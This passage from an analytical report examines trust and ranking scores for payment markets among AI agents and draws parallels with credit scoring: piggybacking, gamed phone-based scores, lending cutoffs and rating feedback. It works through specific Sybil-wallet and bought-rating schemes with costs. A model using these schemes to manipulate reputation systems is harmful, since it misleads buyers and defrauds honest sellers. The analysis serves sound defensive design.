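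*Anduin* gives each buyer its own ranking. The ranking follows routes that go from the buyer to a provider it has already paid, then to another buyer who has paid that provider (a co-user), and then to another provider that the co-user has paid (a candidate).

Suppose a shipping firm has paid a weather agent $5 and wants port data. A ferry company has paid the weather agent $9 and the port-data seller $6. A fishing company has paid the weather agent $2 and the port-data seller $3. *Anduin* has three ways to rate the seller.

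- The flow rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to the seller. The ferry company could carry 6 and the fishing company 2, but the shipping firm's own $5 limits the total, so the rating is 5.
- The sum rating gives each co-user a separate copy of the buyer's $5. The ferry company carries 5 and the fishing company 2, so the rating is 7.
- The amplified rating pools the copies. Two co-users make $10 available, so the ferry company can carry its full 6, and the rating is 8.

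The flow rating often produces ties. If the ferry company has also paid a rival port-data seller $5, the rival scores 5 as well, even though only one co-user has chosen it. The other two ratings also give the rival 5, but under them that score puts it second. In the real data, the flow rating tied several candidates for 78 per cent of buyers.

### Why a false rating costs money

An attacker with a worthless port-data service could open a Sybil wallet and use it to pay the weather agent $1 and its own service $1,000. The attacker gets the $1,000 back but loses the $1, and the service's rating is only 1. *Anduin* proves that this result holds for all three ratings and any number of Sybil wallets.

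1. Every route to the attacker's service ends with a wallet that has paid the service. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has done so, which means that all of these wallets belong to the attacker.
2. Each of them can join a route only by paying one of the buyer's known providers. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of those providers, so this money leaves the attacker's hands.
3. A wallet can't carry more trust than it paid to the known providers.
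4. Adding up the wallets, the rating can't exceed m, the total that the attacker has paid to outsiders.

The attacker has to spend just over $8 at the weather agent to beat the port-data seller's amplified rating of 8, for instance by paying $4.01 from each of two wallets.

The proof limits the rating that a given sum can buy. It doesn't set a minimum price for first place, because that price depends on the honest candidates' scores. A payment to a popular provider also raises the attacker's rating with every buyer who uses that provider, so the attacker doesn't have to pay separately for each victim.

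### Accuracy and attack cost

*Anduin* measures both how well each rule predicts buyers' choices and its attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen rank. Attack cost alone would not be enough, because a ranking that gave every provider the same score would be impossible to manipulate but useless.

To test accuracy, the researchers ranked providers using the 90 days of payments up to 21 June, then looked at the first new provider that each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Each buyer's list had 381 candidates on average. To measure attack cost, they added a fake provider to the records and calculated the cheapest way to put it in first place for all 813 test buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total. In the table, both measures weight payments by dollars plus a fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

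| Rule | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Co-users' total spending at the candidate | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users who paid the candidate (the usual similarity rule) | 23.2% | $358 |
| *Anduin*, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| *Anduin*, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| *Anduin*, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as the similarity rule, and attacking it costs 23 times as much, or 20 per cent of the buyers' spending. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6 per cent, slightly better than the similarity rule, comes from a different version that weights payments by the logarithm of their value. With 813 buyers, the gap between 23.6 and 23.2 per cent is about three buyers' choices, so neither version is clearly more or less accurate than the similarity rule.

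The paper doesn't estimate the cost of an attack on the logarithmic version, which would probably be cheaper than one on the dollar-weighted version. Suppose the shipping firm and the ferry company have each paid the weather agent $100, and the ferry company has also paid an honest port-data seller $100. Each payment has a weight of ln(101), or 4.6, so the honest seller's rating is 4.6. Ten Sybil wallets that each pay the weather agent 60 cents have a combined weight of 10 × ln(1.6), or 4.7. The attacker passes the honest seller's rating for $6, whereas dollar weights would require more than $100.

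The high price of attacking raw usage is also misleading because it covers about 12.8 million fees, as if the rule counted payments. The paper defines the rule as counting distinct buyers, and only 136,646 buyers paid anyone in the 90 days. Outnumbering them with Sybil wallets would cost about $2,300, and an attacker whose facilitator pays the fees might spend almost nothing.

An attack is worthwhile if it earns more than it costs, so the total cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers matters less than the cost for the most valuable ones. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone costs $291 under the amplified rating and only $1.86 under the similarity rule. That buyer spent $12,612 in 90 days. If it spent the same amount in the next 90, a provider that delivers nothing would need to take 2.3 per cent of that spending to break even under the amplified rating. For the 79 largest buyers, who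 account for 91 per cent of the spending, ranking first costs $5,490 under the amplified rating and $53 under the similarity rule.

Lower ranks are also cheaper to reach. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers costs $554 under the amplified rating, or about 68 cents per buyer. A buyer that accepts any provider in the top 25 is in effect using a threshold, and therefore gets much less protection than one that always picks the first.

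### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof assumes that the buyer's known providers are honest. An attacker can become a known provider by selling the buyer something cheap and good. Suppose the attacker owns the weather agent that the shipping firm paid $5. A hundred Sybil wallets can each pay $5 to the weather agent and $5 to the fake port-data service. The attacker gets all the money back and pays $3.40 in fees, at 1.7 cents a payment. Under the sum and amplified ratings, the fake service scores 500. The flow rating stays at 5 because it can't exceed what the buyer has spent, but it is the least accurate of the three. A known provider that the attacker doesn't own could do similar damage by secretly refunding the payments.

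Even when the known providers are honest, the attacker may lose less than the proof implies, because the payments buy real services. A company that already spends $300 on weather data could make those purchases through Sybil wallets and get the endorsements at no extra cost.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. *Anduin* justifies this by saying that such a payment "would reflect genuine service, not manipulation". But a seller could serve its first customers well and then cheat. It could also cheat from the start, since under x402 the buyer signs the payment before seeing the data. If the ferry company pays $6 for a false ship count, its payment raises the seller's rating with the shipping firm as much as a payment for a true count would.

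Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51 per cent of buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment. The most accurate version in the paper counts the different days on which a buyer paid a provider, and it ranked the buyer's next provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers. An attacker has to wait as well as pay to fake this count. The researchers left this version out of their main cost comparison because they couldn't express the waiting in dollars.

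*Anduin*'s accuracy test measures whether a buyer chose a provider, not whether the provider was good. Some of those choices may not have been independent. *Anduin* removes payments from a wallet to itself but describes no step that removes payments between linked wallets, which made up most of the traffic that Ling and colleagues examined. If an operator moves a group of wallets from one of its services to another, any rule that follows co-users will predict the move very well, and the test will count it as a success. Repeating the test without linked wallets would show how much they affect the results.

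The 813 test buyers are also a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 made any payment in the next 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider for the first time. It is unknown how well the ratings would work for the other 99.4 per cent. According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, a joint analysis by Visa and Artemis found that about 4,000 wallets account for roughly 90 per cent of adjusted x402 spending. The active market may therefore not be much bigger than the tested group.

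A buyer with no payment history has no known providers, so it gets no ratings. *Anduin* suggests that such buyers start from a curated list, but then someone must again choose whom to trust. A new seller also has no rating until a co-user pays it. A seller that doesn't want to wait can use the same method as an attacker and buy from its future customers' known providers through wallets that also pay the seller.

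## Lending data: credit scores that change the behaviour they measure

*Anduin* could test whether a buyer chose a provider, but not whether the provider delivered. Lenders can test their scores better because they find out who repays. They have also used scores for long enough to see how people respond. Borrowers find ways to raise their scores, lenders check applicants above a cutoff less carefully, and a bad rating can push a borrower towards the default it predicts.

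### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall badly behind on a debt. Companies that sell scores keep their formulas secret, but *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a model that US Federal Reserve staff built to imitate these formulas.

1. The staff took about 300,000 credit records from June 2003 and followed them until the end of 2004.
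2. They labelled a person "bad" if any account fell 90 or more days behind during the last 18 months of that period, and "good" if the person kept up with payments. They left unclear cases out of the fitting.
3. They divided people into those with at most two accounts (a "thin" file), those with serious past problems, and everyone else. For each group, they chose the measures that best separated good from bad out of 312 candidates, such as the age of the oldest account.
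4. They converted the results into a rank from 0 to 100, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

The score is a rank, not a probability, so a lender has to look up how often past borrowers with the same score defaulted. Suppose a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $400 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when a fifth of borrowers default, because four gains of $100 cancel one loss of $400. It therefore finds the score at which a fifth of past borrowers defaulted and refuses everyone below it. Lenders often use several cutoffs, with cheaper credit above each. On the Federal Reserve's scale, borrowers below about 24 are subprime, the group lenders consider riskiest, and those just above are near-prime.

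### Renting a stranger's credit history

An authorised user may spend on another person's credit card without being liable for the debt. Since 1975, US rules have required lenders to report these accounts for spouses and to consider them when judging an application. Before that, many married women couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in the husband's name. But lenders generally report all authorised users without saying which are spouses, so the companies that make credit scores can't tell spouses from strangers.

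When a cardholder adds a user to a credit card account, the account's whole history appears on that user's credit record at once, even if the account is twenty years old. In 2007, companies began selling access to these histories. A customer paid a fee, and the company gave part of it to a cardholder with a good record, who added the customer to their account. The customer never received the card or its number. This practice is called piggybacking, and it resembles buying an endorsement from a respected reviewer.

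To simulate what a customer could gain, Avery and colleagues added a card account opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments, to each of 232,467 real credit records. The average score rose by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. For people whose oldest account was less than two years old, it rose by 22.4 points, from 37.9 to 60.3.

More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime. About half of those with thin files moved up to near-prime or better, but only 7.9 per cent of those who had paid late at least twice in the past two years reached near-prime. A bought account therefore helps borrowers with little credit history much more than those with a recent bad record.

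These results are close to the most a buyer could gain, because the simulated account was better than most real ones. The simulation doesn't show how many people bought accounts or whether they later defaulted. Avery and colleagues cite a study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts on the records of people who had high scores and still defaulted on their mortgages. That is weak evidence of piggybacking, since more than a third of the people Avery and colleagues could score had such an account.

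Before the trade began, authorised-user accounts hardly affected scores. Removing them from people's records lowered the average score of those who had them by only 0.49 points, and the median change was zero. These figures measure how much the feature mattered when nobody was exploiting it. They would have made it look harmless to a scorer, but they give little indication of how far someone could manipulate it on purpose.

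### How the makers of scores responded

The simplest response is to ignore authorised-user accounts. The US credit bureau Equifax said that VantageScore, a rival to the widely used FICO score, had never counted them, according to the debt-collection news site insideARM.

Avery and colleagues refitted the Federal Reserve model without authorised-user accounts to test how much accuracy it would lose. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was larger for people with thin or short records, whose scores also fell by about 5 points on average. The accounts are most informative about these people, who also gain most from buying one.

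Removing authorised-user accounts from credit scores would also have hurt women, the group the rules were meant to protect. When Fair Isaac, which makes the FICO score, planned this change in 2007, *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) cited a survey in which 61 per cent of people who said they were authorised users were women. By 2010, Fair Isaac had revised its formula to give the accounts less weight.

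Another approach is to separate real users from paid ones. Consumerism Commentary, a personal finance blog, guessed that Fair Isaac could do this because a real user can spend on the card and a paid one can't. A seller could get round such a test by letting the customer make a small purchase.

### Paying people to game a score

In Kenya, lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. An estimated 27 per cent of adults there had an outstanding loan from a digital lender in 2018. Borrowers have learned which phone habits raise their borrowing limits. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports that several digital lenders restricted lending after facing manipulation.

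The same researchers built an app that recorded people's phone use and paid them if it resembled that of someone with a certain trait, such as a high income. They used these payments because financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, as they explain in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The 1,557 participants lived around Nairobi and could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week. The results here come from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the newest full version of the study.

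First, the researchers measured how hard each habit was to change. They recorded ordinary phone use in weeks without rewards, then paid randomly chosen amounts for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. They assumed that each further change costs more effort than the last, which implies that a person chooses

x = x₀ + β/c

where x₀ is the person's usual behaviour, β is the reward for each action and c measures how quickly the effort grows. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text should bring about 29 extra texts a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, so the same reward should bring only two extra calls.

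They then trained two rules to predict each trait. The ordinary rule assumed that people would keep using their phones as before, while the robust rule allowed for the changes the formula predicted. Here are the rules for income, in cents paid per action.

| Behaviour in a week | Difficulty of changing it (c) | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
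| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received between 6 and 10 p.m. | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule deducted money for each text. According to the formula, this should make a typical person send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with three fewer under the robust rule.

Gaming makes scores less accurate when some people do more of it than others. If everyone sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the scorer could subtract the same amount from every payment and lose no accuracy. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Much of the robust rule's benefit came from allowing for these differences.

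### What happened when people saw the rule

In the last stage, some participants knew only which trait the app was looking for. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator for working out their payment. The table gives the typical error across all the traits tested, which is the difference in dollars between what the app paid people and what it would have paid them based on their real traits.

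| Rule | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The robust rule, when shown, had an error only 9.3 per cent higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant for all traits combined, but not for income alone.

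Among participants who couldn't see the rule, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the rules were in the direction that paid more, compared with 75.4 per cent among those who could. Most of the individual estimates were imprecise, but the pattern supports the theory that people who don't know a rule respond in ways its designer didn't plan for.

The researchers also simulated a scorer that keeps refitting an ordinary rule to people's latest behaviour. It did about as well as the robust rule after four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than a rule that was never refitted.

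Phone use predicted the traits poorly, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, and the gain from a robust rule might be quite different for a score that predicts well. Payments also rose gradually with the score, so the experiment doesn't show whether people cluster just above a cutoff. Nearly all the changes in phone use were gaming, because nobody could become more intelligent by sending fewer texts. People would respond to a real lender's score with a mix of gaming and improvement.

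Few scorers could run such a long experiment. An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (August 2026) suggests that they may not need to, because estimates based on one rewarded week per person had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full experiment. Some behaviours were millions of times harder to change than others, so a few extreme values could account for much of that match. Asking people to guess how hard each behaviour was to change worked less well, as the guesses of 171 people had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values.

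### The jump at 620

Lenders also respond to scores, especially where a cutoff determines what they can do with a loan. In US mortgage lending, 620 became an important cutoff on the FICO scale, which runs from 300 to 850. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published research in the 1990s linking about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. The number of mortgages jumps at that score, although a borrower with 619 is almost identical to one with 621.

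*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compares loans on either side of a credit score of 620 to study securitization, in which lenders sell loans to be bundled into investments. Investors were more willing to buy loans above 620. A lender that can easily sell a loan has less reason to spend money finding out whether the borrower is about to lose a job. Default rates should normally fall as scores rise, but among loans with little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below. In an early version of the study, quoted in the blog post *Securitization Means Loss Of Information* (2009), a doubling of securitization is associated with about 20 per cent more defaults.

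Keys and colleagues concluded that securitization had made subprime lenders less careful. They found the effect only where a lender's own checks were likely to matter, and argued that it didn't come from lenders choosing a sensible credit-score cutoff for other reasons.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, think that lenders took the cutoff from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines for assessing applicants, and would have used it even for loans they meant to keep.

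A made-up example shows how this could produce the same jump. Suppose a detailed check costs $300 and catches a quarter of the borrowers who would default, saving $10,000 per default caught. The check pays for itself when the default rate is above 12 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.12 × $10,000 is $300. If borrowers at 620 have a default rate of 12 per cent, the lender should check everyone below that score and nobody above it. The check then cuts the default rate just below 620 to about 9 per cent, while the rate just above stays near 12, even if no loans are sold.

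To separate the two explanations, Bubb and Kaufman looked for and found cutoffs where lenders' behaviour changed but the chance of selling the loan didn't. This suggests that a jump in defaults isn't by itself evidence that securitization made lenders careless. Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) defended their reading.

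The dispute is only about why lenders checked less above a credit score of 620. For a trust score, the fact that they did may matter more than the reason. Under either explanation, people who rely on a cutoff check less carefully above it, so someone just above the line can be a worse risk than someone just below, even if neither has gamed the score.

In November 2025, Fannie Mae removed its minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by its automated system. Loans made since then could show whether lenders still change their behaviour at 620 now that the minimum no longer applies.

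### When lenders collect only what the score records

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied the same problem away from the cutoff, using subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the information they passed on to investors and ignored whatever else they could have learned about a borrower.

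Suppose lenders once met each applicant and turned away people with unstable jobs. Of the borrowers with a score of 640, perhaps 5 per cent defaulted. If lenders then stop asking about jobs, borrowers with that score will include people with unstable work, and perhaps 9 per cent will default, even though their scores are correct and the formula hasn't changed. A model trained on the earlier loans would still predict 5 per cent.

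Rajan and colleagues found that a default model fitted when securitization was low underestimated defaults when it was high, especially among borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most. Refitting the model would correct the average prediction but wouldn't recover the information that lenders had stopped collecting.

### Ratings that cause defaults

A low score can also make a borrower riskier by making credit more expensive. The best-developed model of this concerns companies, which get letter grades from rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P. Some company loans charge more interest when the borrower's rating falls. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models an agency that tries to forecast default accurately when its own ratings affect the interest a company pays, and therefore when the company's owners decide to default.

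A company pays yearly interest that depends on its rating, and the rating agency requires it to have a certain amount of cash left over.

| Rating | Interest | Cash that must be left over |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $20 |
| B | $65 | $10 |
| C | $80 | $0 |

A company that brings in $71 a year keeps its A rating, since it has $21 left after paying $50 in interest. If its income falls to $69, it has $19 left and drops to B. Its interest then rises to $65, which leaves $4, so it drops to C. Its interest rises again to $80, which it can't pay. A $2 loss of income has caused a default, although the company could easily have paid the interest on an A rating.

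A credit rating agency can cause the default it predicts by downgrading the borrower. Manso shows that small shocks can lead to immediate default or a fall of several rating grades at once, even when the agency aims only at accuracy. He argues that agencies should also consider how a rating affects a borrower's survival.

Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi (2010), in *Performance-Sensitive Debt*, proved that this type of loan leads to earlier default than a fixed-rate loan of the same market value. In their data, however, companies that chose it were more likely to improve their ratings, probably because companies that expect to do well are more willing to accept the risk. Comparing the two groups of borrowers would therefore hide the harm. Measuring the harm requires a rating change unrelated to the company itself.

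*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* finds that ratings change company behaviour, using the "sovereign ceiling", the agencies' practice of rarely rating a company above its own country. When an agency downgrades a country, companies at the ceiling are often downgraded too, while similar companies rated below it keep their ratings. The downgraded companies faced higher borrowing costs and cut back on investment and borrowing. This is good evidence that a rating itself can affect a company, but the study does not measure whether more of the downgraded companies default.

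Rating agencies seem to know that a downgrade can hurt a company. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade a company when doing so would raise its interest costs. The agencies may be trying to help the company survive, as Manso recommends. But the effect is stronger for their most profitable clients, which points to a conflict of interest. Banks that make the loans account for this conflict when pricing them, while investors who buy the loans later do so less.

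*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that the agencies have blamed past errors on the complexity of mortgage investments, so it studies these company loans, which are simpler and better established. Herpfer and Maturana conclude that the agencies' settlements with the US government over inflated ratings haven't stopped the practice.

### The people nobody lends to

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a score is too generous to some group, the group's defaults will reveal the mistake, but if it is too harsh, the lender refuses them and sees no repayments that could correct it. The remaining errors are therefore mostly unfair refusals.

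Data from several lenders help, because a person refused by one may borrow from another. Even so, more than a fifth of the records in the Federal Reserve's sample had too little information or recent activity to produce a score. Avery and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted repayment on accounts opened in the following six months, so the test left out applicants whom every lender refused during that time.

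Repayments by borrowers with similar scores can be a misleading guide to how refused applicants would have repaid. For example, if lenders check applicants below the 620 cutoff more carefully, the ones they accept are better risks than their scores suggest, and their repayments will make the refused applicants look safer than they are.

A lender can get better data by accepting a few applicants at random from below its cutoff. Suppose it makes 200 such loans and, as in the earlier example, a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $400. If 25 per cent default, the lender loses $5,000 and confirms that the cutoff was sensible. If only 15 per cent default, it makes $5,000 and learns that it has been turning away good customers.

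### How far the comparison goes for agents

Some of these findings have counterparts in data on agents, but others carry over only by analogy.

| In lending | In a market of agents | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People with short records gain most from a bought account | One top rating lifts the median rated agent past 90 | Registry data |
| Lenders check less above a cutoff | Buyers might stop checking sellers that pass a threshold | Analogy |
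| Refused applicants leave no repayment record | Sellers below a threshold get fewer orders and so fewer ratings | Analogy |
| A bad rating raises borrowing costs | A bad score reduces income, and perhaps the money available to improve | Analogy |
| The law ties a debt to a person | An owner can abandon an identity | Registry design |
| Each person normally has one credit file | One owner can hold many identities | Registry design |

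Missing data could be a worse problem for agents than for borrowers. Suppose the port-data seller averages 80 and then fixes its ship counts. It needs new top ratings to reach 90, but if most buyers require a 90, it will have few customers to rate it. An honest seller could be stuck at that level for a long time, while a dishonest one would buy the ratings for a few cents. Buyers could help by sending a small share of cheap orders to sellers below 90, as a lender can with loans.

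Success could reinforce itself in the same way. A seller that starts at 91 gets orders, and the ratings from those orders make its score harder to move. An equally good seller that starts at 89 because of one unlucky rating may get no orders, and so no new ratings. After a few months, their records could differ widely even though their services are the same. Nobody seems to have measured this in a market of agents.

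Piggybacking also shows that a bought reputation helps more when new identities are easy to get. A borrower who buys a place on a stranger's card has to add it to their own credit file, where any late payments greatly reduce the benefit. An agent's owner can attach a bought rating to a new identity with no history. The equivalent in lending would be letting every customer start a thin file whenever they wanted.

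Lenders also have more reliable outcome data than agent markets do. A lender's own accounts record when a loan is 90 days late, and the borrower can't erase that by opening another account. On ERC-8004, the main record of whether an agent did a good job is the same feedback that people manipulate. Refitting a trust score to that feedback could make it reward more convincing fakes. Surprise test purchases would provide independent evidence, but someone has to pay for them and know the right answer.

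Events also move more slowly in lending. It took 18 months to find out who was "bad" in the Federal Reserve's data, and Avery and colleagues analysed the piggybacking trade about three years after it began. Software can respond much faster, as it did in the burst of self-payments on x402. But a buyer may also find out within a day whether a ship count was right, so a scorer with good outcome data could correct its mistakes faster than a lender can.

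A marketplace could borrow the Kenyan design by paying randomly chosen sellers to raise one feature at a time and measuring how much each feature moves. Unverified ratings are so easy to post that their c would be tiny, and the robust method would probably give them a weight close to zero.
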